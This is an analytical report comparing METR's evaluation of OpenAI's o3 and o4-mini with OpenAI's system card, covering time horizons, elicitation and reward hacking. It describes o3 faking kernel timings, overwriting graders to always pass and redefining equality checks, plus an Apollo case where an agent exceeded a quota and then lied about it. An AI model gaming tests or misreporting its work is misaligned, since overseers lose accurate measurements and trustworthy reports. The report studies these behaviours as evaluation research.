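# METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini compared with OpenAI's system card

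## The two documents and how they were published

On April 16, 2025, OpenAI released two AI models, o3 and o4-mini, along with a system card, a document describing the models' safety tests and their results. METR, a research nonprofit that had early access to both models, published its own report the same day. OpenAI summarized that report in about one page of the 33-page card. Anyone who read only the card relied on this summary for METR's findings, so this reference report examines how faithful it was.

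o3 and the smaller o4-mini are reasoning models. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train them to think a problem through before answering. They could also use tools while thinking, for instance to search the web, run Python code or crop an image.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. For most of its history it has measured what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. It had tested OpenAI models before o3 and o4-mini. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023 and continuing with GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1 and, seven weeks before o3, GPT-4.5.

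### How METR tests a model

A developer gives METR a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some point in its training. The checkpoint may differ from the public version, and results for one apply to the other only as far as the two behave alike. OpenAI writes in the system card that outside testers received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but in the passage on METR it mentions only "earlier checkpoints."

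A language model only produces text, so METR runs it inside a scaffold, software that lets the model run commands, use tools and work through a task in steps. The scaffold for o3 was basic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, a review of the release that quotes METR's report at length, the model could run Python and Bash commands, change the time limit on them and submit an answer. Better prompts, more tools or a more suitable scaffold can raise a model's score, and evaluators call finding these improvements elicitation. A test with little elicitation therefore shows only the minimum a model can do. OpenAI gives the same caveat about its own tests in the system card, calling the results "a lower bound for potential capabilities."

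METR drew its tasks mainly from two collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) is a broad set of software tasks that METR timed skilled people completing. RE-Bench is a small set of hard AI research engineering tasks, such as making one operation on a graphics chip run as fast as possible. RE-Bench scores often have no upper limit, since a faster program always scores higher. The human timings let METR express a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. For o3, this was about an hour and a half. METR had published HCAST and its paper on time horizons only a month earlier.

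Two kinds of behavior can distort such a measurement. In reward hacking, which METR also calls cheating, a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring or the task setup instead of doing the task. If this goes undetected, the model looks more capable than it is. In sandbagging, a model deliberately performs below its ability, so it looks less capable if the evaluator doesn't notice. To find out whether an odd result was deliberate, an evaluator would look at the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI showed outside users only a summary of o3's chain of thought.

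### The card's section on outside testers

OpenAI put the outside work in a section titled "Third Party Assessments," which has a passage on each of three organizations and a single sentence on two government institutes.

| Tester | Subject | What OpenAI published in the card |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Autonomous capabilities | A summary of about a page, a chart and a link to METR's full report |
| Apollo Research | Deception and scheming | A summary, plus an appendix with some of Apollo's results |
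| Pattern Labs | Cybersecurity | A summary with success rates and a link to the firm's home page |
| U.S. AI Safety Institute | Cyber and biological capabilities | The fact of early access, without results |
| U.K. AI Security Institute | Cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous capabilities; an early version of the safeguards | The fact of early access, without results |

Apollo looked for scheming, which it defines as an AI covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. It gave the model a goal and strongly nudged it to follow that goal. In one test, an agent had a quota of 100 computing credits and was told not to change it. The agent raised the quota to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original quota. Pattern Labs gave the models 36 hacking challenges. o3 solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the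 4 hard ones.

Each of the three passages includes a mild assessment of how serious the findings are. METR did not think its results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. Apollo thought scheming was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, but warned that it could cause smaller harms without proper monitoring. Pattern Labs expected o3 to give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

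The British institute also tested autonomy, but OpenAI included none of its findings in the system card, so METR's are the only outside results on autonomy there. The passage on METR is also the only one that links to a full report by the tester, and the only one with a stated author. Zvi remarked on the lack of a link for Apollo. OpenAI briefly describes who METR is, how long it worked and what OpenAI shared with it, then links to the report and writes, "The following is OpenAI's summary of the report." The passages on Apollo and Pattern Labs have no such statement, so a reader cannot tell who wrote them.

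OpenAI deserves credit for the label and the link. Readers who doubted the summary could open the original the same day, and the label made it hard to mistake OpenAI's wording for METR's. Zvi criticized much else about the release but praised OpenAI for having a system card ready at launch, while Google had not yet published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, many readers of a 33-page document will not follow a link in it, and those readers saw only the summary of METR's work.

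OpenAI has since revised the system card, but the web version it now hosts contains the METR passage word for word from the 2025 PDF. That version gives its publication date as March 1, 2024, evidently by mistake. On April 24, 2026, OpenAI added a section on chains of thought directly after the third-party section. It covered two related products, Codex and o3 Operator, in separate addenda linked from the card's landing page. OpenAI notes at the top of the web version that the system is no longer in production.

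### OpenAI's decision to release the models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds for deciding whether a model needs special safeguards. Version 2 covered three areas of severe risk, which OpenAI calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and determined that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached the "High" threshold in any of them. The framework therefore did not require a Safeguards Report, though OpenAI wrote that it had put significant protections in place anyway.

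The models came closest to the threshold in biology. OpenAI wrote that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would cross the threshold. It expected models to cross it in the near future. In cybersecurity, neither model could break through a simulated company network, or even a much simpler two-machine setup, unless the testers gave it part of the solution as code.

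OpenAI ran five sets of tests for AI self-improvement, the category closest to METR's subject. The o3 launch candidate did well on tightly specified coding work and reproduced 44% of a sample of code changes by OpenAI's staff. It scored 18% on PaperBench, which tests how well an agent can replicate published AI research from scratch. OpenAI concluded from the weak results on open-ended tasks that the models lacked the capabilities for a High rating.

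METR's measurements are not among those five sets. They appear in an earlier chapter of the card. OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group reviewed "the results of our Preparedness evaluations" but does not say whether the group also considered METR's. This fits a later post in which OpenAI wrote that independent evaluations supplement those it conducts under the framework. The release therefore probably did not depend on the METR passage. The passage mainly served to inform the public, so its wording matters. METR's finding that the models were ahead of its own projections is consistent with OpenAI's finding that they fell short of High, because a model can improve faster than expected and still be below a fixed threshold.

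The line was new, because o3 and o4-mini were the first models OpenAI launched under Version 2 of its framework, which it had published days before. Zvi put the gap at two days. He asked whether a company that found a problem with a model could change the framework just before release so that it no longer blocked the release. He did not believe OpenAI had done this, but said he would not know if it had.

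### The terms of METR's work on o3

METR labels its evaluation of o3 and o4-mini a "Partnership" and its tests of DeepSeek models "No company involvement." It says it accepts no compensation for any of the evaluations on its list. An older version of the list, METR's *Evaluation reports*, includes the same statement and states that METR works with developers to understand the models' capabilities and to try out arrangements for third-party evaluation.

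METR receives no fee, but OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies give it access to models and free tokens, the units used to meter model use. METR calls the quantity significant and uses the tokens for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Donations and a small contract from the European AI Office pay for the rest of its work, and it now refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. An organization that needs early access to models to do its job has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies that grant it, however it is funded. METR says that its reports on companies will disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

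The terms on confidentiality and on OpenAI's review of METR's text are harder to establish. Neither is mentioned in OpenAI's card or in Zvi's extracts from METR's report, although the extracts do cover access to information. In a note on independence at the start of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, METR (2026) stated that it had worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. METR explained that the review was required because of the sensitivity of the information it had received. It had received much more information for that model than for o3, including the raw chain of thought, so the 2026 terms are poor evidence for those of April 2025.

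METR (2026) gives more detail on how it generally protects developers' confidential information. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and only the researchers on an evaluation can see what the model wrote. Staff may use only public information when commenting on a company. METR described these rules in February 2026 and does not say when each one took effect.

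### How to compare the two texts

The fairest way to judge the summary is to compare METR's wording with OpenAI's point by point. A point counts as kept if the system card makes the same claim at about the same strength, softened if the card makes a weaker, narrower or vaguer version of the claim, and omitted if the card leaves it out entirely. An omission alone proves little, because a one-page summary has to leave things out. It means more if METR presented the point as necessary for understanding the results, or if most of the omissions skew the summary in the same direction.

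This comparison takes METR's wording from the passages that Zvi quotes. Zvi thought the testing inadequate and the models' behavior alarming, so his selection probably favors METR's more worrying statements. The extracts can show that OpenAI changed or dropped something METR wrote, but not that OpenAI added anything, because a sentence in the card that matches none of them may come from another part of METR's report.

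In its system card, OpenAI softened METR's complaint about limited information. METR wrote that it "had limited access to information about the model" that was important for interpreting the results, though it acknowledged that OpenAI had shared helpful information on some of its own evaluations. In the card, OpenAI writes that it shared "a subset of their internal evaluation results" and provided context to help METR interpret its findings. The word "subset" shows that METR did not see everything, but a reader would not guess from OpenAI's account that METR thought it lacked information it needed.

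A smaller difference is that METR's newsletter called the work a "preliminary evaluation" of o3 and o4-mini. The METR passage in the system card doesn't include "preliminary" or any equivalent, and says only that METR "evaluated" the models.

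## Measured capability and how far METR may have underestimated it

METR's main results were time horizons of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. OpenAI included both numbers in the system card but left out that METR expected that the models could do better. How much the omission matters depends on how much better they could do and on what a longer horizon would mean in practice.

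### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues developed the measure at METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST and take people between a minute and 30 hours. Another seven came from RE-Bench, each with a fixed length of eight hours. The team wrote the other 66, which are single steps lasting 30 seconds or less, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files. With these short tasks, METR could measure models as old as GPT-2. One task closer to o3's level is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. It takes a skilled person 56 minutes.

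The team then timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity on the tasks. They had about five years of experience on average, and their attempts totaled 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which predicts model performance better than an ordinary average does. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

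Next, the model attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as either a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the success threshold at roughly human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, the model has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

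$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. METR knows $t$ for every task and finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit the model's successes and failures. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives $\sigma(0)$, or 50%. METR gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that being good at one kind of puzzle isn't enough to give a model a long horizon.

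With natural logarithms and a slope of 1, the formula simplifies to $1/(1+t/h)$. The table uses this illustrative slope to show the effect of doubling a 1.5-hour horizon.

| Human time for the task | Success with a 1.5-hour horizon | Success with a 3-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 92% |
| 1.5 hours | 50% | 67% |
| 3 hours | 33% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 16% | 27% |

So a model with a 1.5-hour horizon still fails some shorter tasks and completes some longer ones. The 1.5 hours refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long the model works on them.

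The illustrative slope is close to o3's actual slope. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, lists METR's figures for o3 as 1 hour 32 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%, which imply a slope of about 0.9. The choice of 50% matters, because anyone who needed o3 to succeed 80% of the time could rely on it only for tasks less than a quarter as long.

### The results and the trend

Kwa and colleagues had found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 onward. o3 was ahead of that pace. METR had measured a horizon of 54 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released less than two months before o3. At that pace, the best horizon would have reached at most about 66 minutes by o3's release, but METR measured about 90 minutes for o3.

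In a revised version of the paper that includes o3, Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days and found that o3 lies further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). They were more cautious about individual models' horizons, which are less reliable than the trend. Tasks that take people the same time can differ widely in difficulty for a model, so a task set that happens to be easy or hard raises or lowers every model's horizon together.

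OpenAI wrote in the card that METR had used an updated set of tasks and that the results were "not directly comparable with previous work by METR." METR staff later explained that the update consisted of newer tasks, clearer instructions and bug fixes, with no change of focus, and that METR had run the models on both versions. The bar chart of horizons used the updated tasks, on which METR also retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trend chart used the original tasks for every model, including o3 and o4-mini, so METR's finding that o3 was above the trend from its previous work compares results on the same tasks.

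The revised paper gives o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes, against about 90 in the April report. The 20-minute difference between the two METR analyses shows how approximate these numbers are.

Different token limits raised another doubt about the comparison. o3 and o4-mini could apparently write up to 16 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, against 2 million for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR staff replied that they had set the 2 million limit high enough not to hold a model back and mostly did not expect a higher one to help, but that this might be out of date and a colleague was checking. The paper supports their view for older models, most of which stopped improving long before they reached their limits, but its cost data don't include o3. The larger allowance probably explains little of o3's lead.

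### Why o3 did poorly on RE-Bench

METR's report also included a chart of RE-Bench scores, on which o3 did worse than some older models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This seemed to conflict with o3 having the longest time horizon METR had measured, and some readers wondered whether that measurement was a fluke.

The two results are compatible. The chart covered only five tasks, while the horizon was estimated from almost 200. RE-Bench tasks are also far longer than o3's horizon. With the illustrative slope, a model with a 1.5-hour horizon should succeed at an eight-hour task only 16% of the time, so weak results on RE-Bench are roughly what one would expect. o3 did better elsewhere in the set, where it and o4-mini solved some tasks of more than an hour on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored close to zero, including a few of more than four hours that nearly every earlier model had failed.

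RE-Bench is also hard for people. In the 2024 paper that introduced it, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Of those attempts, 18% scored zero and only 24% matched or beat the reference solutions. With so few tasks and such a wide spread of scores, one or two bad results can change how models rank.

A METR researcher suggested that o3 in particular did badly because the tasks used in its training might resemble HCAST more than RE-Bench. It may also have wasted attempts on cheating, which it tried more often on RE-Bench and which METR scored as failure. Neither explanation is established, and o3 may have done better than it appears to in the chart. In the revised paper, o3 reached the human threshold in 40% of its RE-Bench attempts, compared with 7% for o1 and 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures are how often a model passes a fixed threshold on seven tasks, whereas METR's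 RE-Bench analyses often use the best score from a group of attempts, which may explain some of the disagreement between the paper and the chart. Either way, the RE-Bench chart is weak evidence against o3's horizon.

### METR's reasons for expecting more

METR thought the measured horizons were too low. Zvi quotes it as stating that it "conducted no elicitation of o3 and o4-mini's capabilities," and his extracts include this passage from its list of limitations:

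> Minor limitation: This evaluation was conducted in a relatively short time

METR said it had tested the models only with simple scaffolds and expected more elicitation work to improve their performance. For example, when it evaluated o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, three engineer-weeks of elicitation more than doubled a precursor of the time horizon metric.

An engineer-week is one engineer working for a week, so this was a modest effort. Kwa and colleagues describe the kind of scaffold that METR used for o1. In METR's default scaffold, the model proposes one command, the software runs it, and the model sees the output and proposes another. In the o1 scaffold, the model wrote a plan before each command, then suggested three commands that followed the plan and three that ignored it, to get a wider range of ideas. It scored all six twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and the software ran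 the command with the highest average.

The researchers read 32 of o1's failed attempts and found that in half of them the model had given up too early, submitting nonsense or work it hadn't checked. A scaffold that makes a model reconsider before it acts can prevent some of those failures without making the model smarter.

Evaluators can also spend more on each task. More than 80% of the successful runs in the paper cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged, so an evaluator could often let a model try a task many times, keep the best result, and still spend less than an expert would charge. Earlier research had substantially improved scores on some of the tasks this way. The cost figures do not cover o3, but METR could clearly have used more computing before its agents became uneconomical.

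The human timings are a separate source of underestimation, which better elicitation would not correct. METR uses only successful attempts to time tasks, and on the longer tasks more than half of the attempts often failed. If the people who succeeded were unusually fast or lucky, the task is longer than its rating, and a model that completes it should have a longer time horizon. Kwa and colleagues expected some underestimation from this and had less confidence in the ratings of long tasks.

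### Was the limitation minor?

Zvi objected to METR's label, writing, "That seems like a major limitation to me." He argued that METR's chart would look very different if three engineer-weeks could double o3's performance as they had o1's.

The main reason to doubt him is that o1 was an unusual case. METR built a different scaffold for o1 because the model seemed to struggle with using tools, responding to feedback and acting as an agent. Part of the gain therefore came from working around weaknesses that o3 may not have shared, since OpenAI had trained o3 to use tools while it reasoned. A model without those weaknesses has less to gain from an elaborate scaffold. The o1 figure also concerns a forerunner of the time horizon, and doubling that measure may not double the time horizon.

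METR's own forecasting work is another reason to call the limitation minor. Kwa and colleagues estimated when models would be able to complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. They chose that length partly because models that can do such tasks might be capable of catastrophic actions. Starting from o1's horizon, they calculated that halving the horizon would delay that date by only 0.6 years. If horizons took twice as long to double, the delay would be 4.8 years. A twofold error in one model's score is therefore small for anyone interested in the long-run trend.

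The same arithmetic supports METR's conclusion about risk. With a 1.5-hour horizon, o3 was nearly seven doublings short of month-long tasks, and with a 3-hour horizon it would still have been nearly six short. If METR's reason for not considering o3 a significant catastrophic risk was that the model could not work alone for long enough, one more doubling would hardly have changed its conclusion.

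Zvi's case is stronger if the question is how capable o3 was. A doubling of the horizon equals seven months of progress at the long-run rate. It is also larger than o3's measured lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a factor of about 1.7. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, METR measured its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, according to tdko. An o3 with a doubled horizon would have exceeded that four months earlier. An uncertainty this large is hard to call minor in a report whose main result is the horizon.

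People who use a model after its release also have much longer than three weeks to improve their scaffolds, and they have commercial reasons to do so. The capability they achieve is more relevant to safety than METR's measurement, which was always likely to be lower.

The o1 comparison also affects estimates of how fast models were improving. The revised paper gives o1 a horizon of 39 minutes, after two to three engineer-weeks of elicitation, and o3 a horizon of 110 minutes, nearly three times as long. If elicitation doubled o1's horizon too, o1 would have scored under 20 minutes without it, and o3's horizon would be more than five times as long in a like-for-like comparison. This is speculative, because METR reported the doubling only for the precursor. But comparing a carefully elicited o1 with an o3 that got no elicitation can only understate the progress between them.

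On balance, the limitation was minor for METR's conclusion about catastrophic risk but major for the horizon as a measure of o3's ability. A doubling was possible but probably not the most likely outcome, given how much help o1 had needed. METR's label would have been less open to objection if METR had specified whether it applied to the risk conclusion or the horizon.

These results don't imply that o3 could do 90 minutes of a typical programmer's work, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. Kwa and colleagues scored the tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Each additional feature was associated with a drop of about eight percentage points in the success rate, after controlling for task length. The average task had a score of 3.2, while they estimated that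 writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

The people METR timed were also new to each task. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it, and the models' success rates matched the contractors' times much better than the staff's. A task at the limit of o3's ability might take a newcomer 90 minutes but someone who knows the code only 5 to 18 minutes. Better elicitation could raise o3's score on METR's tasks, but it would not change the gap between newcomers and maintainers.

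### What OpenAI wrote in the card

OpenAI included METR's main capability results in the system card. It gave both models' time horizons, explained that they refer to 50% success, and stated that the models exceeded other public models and METR's projections from earlier trends. A company trying to play down its models' abilities would have had an obvious reason to omit that last finding. OpenAI also mentioned that METR scored successful reward hacks as zero and had changed its task set.

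OpenAI wrote that METR's evaluation aims to estimate which tasks AI agents can "reliably" complete. That word is loose, because few readers would call a model reliable if it fails half the time. The definition in OpenAI's next sentence corrects this impression, though the 20-minute horizon at 80% success is closer to what most people mean by "reliably."

The system card omits METR's expectation of higher performance, along with the simple scaffolds, the lack of elicitation and the o1 comparison. It comes closest in a sentence on what more robust safety testing might involve, which lists "accounting for known elicitation gaps" alongside testing models during development and testing for sandbagging. A specialist might guess from this that METR's evaluation had such a gap, but most readers would take it as general advice, because nothing connects it to the 1 hour 30 minutes printed below. OpenAI's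 warning that test results are only a lower bound doesn't supply the missing information either, since OpenAI attached it to its own evaluations.

OpenAI's system card makes the 1 hour 30 minute figure for o3 look firmer than METR believed it to be, and a clause saying that METR expected more would have fixed this. OpenAI could fairly reply that METR had called the lack of elicitation a minor limitation. But the card does mention the change in the task set, which matters less because it affects comparisons with METR's older numbers. The lack of elicitation affects whether 1 hour 30 minutes is a fair estimate of what o3 could do or only the least it could do.

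### Later measurements

METR's estimate for o3 has held up reasonably well. The figure of 1 hour 32 minutes that tdko listed alongside GPT-5's in August 2025 is almost identical to the one in the card, and the 110 minutes in the revised paper is close. METR therefore gets similar results when it measures o3 in its usual way, but this is little evidence of what three weeks of work on a better scaffold would have produced, so it does not settle the argument over elicitation.

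Later results have also made o3's place above the trend look less like an accident and more like an early sign of faster progress. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a new task set and new testing software, and most of the results fell within the earlier margins of error. The overall trend since 2021 stayed similar, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according to a forum post titled *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source that tracks METR's data, put it at about 129 days as of October 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. Even the upper end of that range is well below the 207 days in the paper.

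Metavert gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model less than a year newer than o3. That is eight times o3's horizon, although the task sets differ. METR had measured the model by February 2026 and first reported about 14.5 hours, but lowered the figure after correcting a mistake in how it had fitted the curve.

METR's method is becoming harder to apply to models this capable. In its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), METR said that most of the tasks behind its original horizons took people eight hours or less, and that it needed to add much longer ones. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time, and those now take people days to complete and are very expensive to time. METR warns on its page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some releases. Metavert's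 October 2026 summary lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published horizon.

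## Reward hacking rates, examples and METR's later count

METR estimated in April 2025 that o3 cheated in 1% to 2% of all its task attempts. OpenAI wrote "roughly 1%" in the system card. Both figures average two very different sets of tasks, and METR later found far more cheating in one set than it had counted in April.

### The April count

In the passages that Zvi quotes, METR gives the counts behind its estimate.

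| Task set | Attempts | Cheating identified | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 164 | 7 | 4.3% |
| HCAST | Over 1,000 | 8 | Under 0.8% |
| Both | Over 1,164 | 15 | Under 1.3% |

RE-Bench accounted for about a seventh of the attempts but nearly half of the cheating. The pooled rate therefore depends as much on METR's mix of tasks as on o3. If METR had made equal numbers of attempts on the two sets and seen the same rates, the pooled rate would have been about 2.5%.

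Cheating was uneven within RE-Bench as well. METR found 5 cases in 24 attempts (21%) at a single task. If those 24 attempts are among the 164, the other RE-Bench tasks had 2 cases in 140 attempts (1.4%). "Roughly 1%" is about right for HCAST but far below o3's rate on the task where METR caught it cheating most often.

### What o3 did

In that task, Optimize a Kernel, the model must speed up one operation on a graphics chip by writing a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip. The scoring program runs the kernel, compares its output with a known correct answer and records its running time. The intended solution is to reorganize the computation so that the chip does it faster.

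In one attempt, METR ran o3 in a version of AIDE, a scaffold in which a model writes a solution, scores it and keeps revising it. o3 immediately decided to have its program copy the reference solution's output instead of computing anything, and in a code comment it called this a "cheating route." After further revisions it tampered with the time measurement, which let it record any duration. In another attempt with AIDE, o3 replaced the function that judged its submission with one that always reported success, and got a perfect score.

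In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* added more examples. In one, o3 was again supposed to write a fast kernel. Its program searched the running scoring program for the answer the scorer had already computed, then returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the kernel appeared almost infinitely fast. In another, o3 redefined the equality test so that any comparison between its output and the correct answer came out true.

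These later examples come from the version of o3 that OpenAI released, while METR's rates are for an earlier version. METR saw similar results with both, so OpenAI did not eliminate the cheating before release.

### How METR scored the cheating

METR's rule that identified cheating counts as failure matters most on RE-Bench. With uncapped scores and only the best attempt in a group counting, one successful hack can determine the result for the whole group. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of containing a hack, the chance that a group of $k$ attempts contains at least one is

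$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At the kernel task's rate of 5 hacks in 24 runs, about 85% of groups of eight runs would contain at least one hack (the group size is chosen here for illustration). If the hack worked, the group's best score would come from cheating. METR reported that o3's total RE-Bench score would have been "well beyond expert performance" if METR had not handled the seven cases correctly.

HCAST scores are capped at 1, so a reward hack can't score higher than an honest success. Counting the eight HCAST cases as successes would have lengthened o3's time horizon by about five minutes, or roughly 6%. Better elicitation could have lengthened it by many times that amount. The adjustment for reward hacking was "a pretty big deal," as Zvi called it, for RE-Bench but not for the time horizon.

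METR can only correct for cheating that it notices. An undetected hack that worked would count as a success and make o3 look more capable than it was. The effect on the horizon is probably small, though. If METR missed as many HCAST cases as it caught, they would add only about another five minutes.

### What OpenAI wrote about the cheating

| METR's April report | System card | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
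| o3 cheated in 1% to 2% of attempts | "roughly 1% of all task attempts" | Softened |
| Rates differed between tasks | "the frequency varied across tasks" | Kept |
| Separate counts for RE-Bench and HCAST | None | Omitted |
| Timing hacks on the kernel task, 5 of 24 attempts | The same example and numbers | Kept |
| Identified cheating counts as failure | Successful reward hacks score 0 | Kept |
| Scores would have been much higher on RE-Bench and slightly higher on HCAST without this rule | None | Omitted |
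| o3 cheats even when it clearly understands that this is against the user's and OpenAI's intentions | None | Omitted |
| Other adversarial behavior might follow | Only that o3 might hide its abilities | Mostly omitted |

OpenAI chose a damaging example and described it clearly. The rate of 5 in 24 is the highest in the passages Zvi quotes, and OpenAI called these "successful attempts" to tamper with the scoring, while METR wrote only "attempts." An attentive reader could tell from that rate that the 1% average hid a much higher rate in some cases.

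The average is a fair rounding of METR's 15 identified cases. But METR had estimated a range of 1–2%, presumably to allow for cases it had missed, and OpenAI reported only the bottom of it. Zvi inserted a correction when quoting the sentence. The Decoder's news article on the release, *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*, used METR's range. On its own, the difference is minor.

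The card's more serious omission is METR's judgment about o3's understanding. METR wrote that o3 appeared more prone to sophisticated cheating, "even when the model clearly understands this behavior is misaligned" with what the user and OpenAI want. Clearer instructions should solve the problem if a model cheats because it has misread a task, but they may not help if it knows that nobody wants the shortcut and takes it anyway. Users then also have less reason to trust it with other tasks. METR drew this conclusion itself in a passage the card also omits, writing that the cheating suggested "other types of adversarial or malign behavior" might appear, whatever the model claimed about its intentions.

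METR interpreted the model's behavior without access to its chain of thought, so it is reasonable to doubt METR's interpretation. OpenAI had the chain of thought and was better placed to check that interpretation. It could have reported METR's judgment and disagreed with it.

OpenAI could also point out that METR didn't consider the cheating dangerous in itself. In June, METR called it "relatively benign (if annoying)," because o3 cheated in obvious ways and openly described what it was doing. METR was concerned about later models, warning that if developers penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR thought it safer to use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and fix them.

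### The June recount

METR's June post, published seven weeks after the release, gave a rate for HCAST close to April's and a very different one for RE-Bench.

| | April 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST | Under 0.8% | 0.7% |
| RE-Bench | 4.3% | More than 43 times the HCAST rate, or about 30% |
| Task with the highest reported rate | 21% | 100% |

Applying the June rates to the number of attempts in April gives a pooled rate of about 5%, several times the figure in either April document. The task that o3 hacked in every run was apparently Optimize LLM Foundry, in which a model must speed up a script that trains a language model.

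METR offered several possible reasons why reward hacking rates differed between the two task sets. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have led o3 to consider bypassing it. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR used different scaffolds for them.

METR detected cheating differently in each set. On RE-Bench, staff looked for suspiciously high scores and read those runs. They found cheating in three families of tasks, then read every o3 run in those families. On HCAST, where scores are capped, METR had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read o3's output and flag possible cheating. Both methods raised many false alarms, so staff reviewed the flagged runs by hand before counting any as cheating.

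To see how much each method missed, METR tried both on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The monitoring model found four hacks and the check for high scores found three, with two in common. METR concluded that it might be significantly underestimating the cheating. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations, and the same method gives an estimated total of 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6 hacks. By that estimate, which METR did not make itself, the monitor caught two-thirds of the hacks and the score check caught half. The numbers are tiny, and the true total is higher if both methods tend to miss the same subtle cases.

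### Why the April count was lower

METR doesn't explain why its RE-Bench figure rose from 4.3% to about 30%. It may have used different runs, a different number of runs or a different definition of cheating, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The April count was probably lower mainly because METR's detection was crude. METR wrote in June that reading every run in a family turned up far more cheating than looking for high scores, because many hacks failed to produce one. If METR relied mainly on high scores in April, it would have missed most of the cheating. This would also explain why the HCAST rate barely changed, since METR describes no comparable full reading of the HCAST runs. Eight cases in about 1,100 attempts would give 0.7%, so the June figure for HCAST may just repeat the April count.

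A broader definition may account for part of the rise. In one RE-Bench task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers to a set of programming problems from its files, although the files contained no answers. METR counted this as reward hacking because o3 had probably learned to do it in training, but acknowledged that it was unclear whether this was "cheating". METR was stricter with another task, in which models often used forbidden operations, and left it out of a count because the models might have forgotten the rule.

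The short testing period probably contributed too. Reading runs by hand is slow, and in April METR had to fit it into a three-week evaluation. But METR has not said it would have read every run with more time, so the evidence for this is indirect.

The undercount affects the estimate of how often o3 cheats much more than the measure of its ability. A failed hack got a low score anyway, so finding it later doesn't change the capability results. OpenAI could not have reported in April what METR found in June, but it left "roughly 1%" in place when it revised the web version of the card in 2026, although METR's higher figure had been public for most of a year.

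### Did o3 know that it was cheating?

Older examples of reward hacking often had an innocent explanation. An AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners had no idea what the objects in the game represented, so it couldn't have known that it wasn't playing as intended. METR argued that this explanation no longer works for models like o3. After o3 had planned to take the answer from the scoring program in the kernel task, METR asked whether the plan matched the user's intention. o3 answered no all 10 times. But on some other tasks it reliably answered yes, so METR's argument doesn't cover every case.

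A "no" afterward shows only that o3 can recognize cheating when asked, and o3 may not have considered the question while it was working. The "cheating route" comment is better evidence that o3 knew it was cheating, because o3 wrote it during the attempt.

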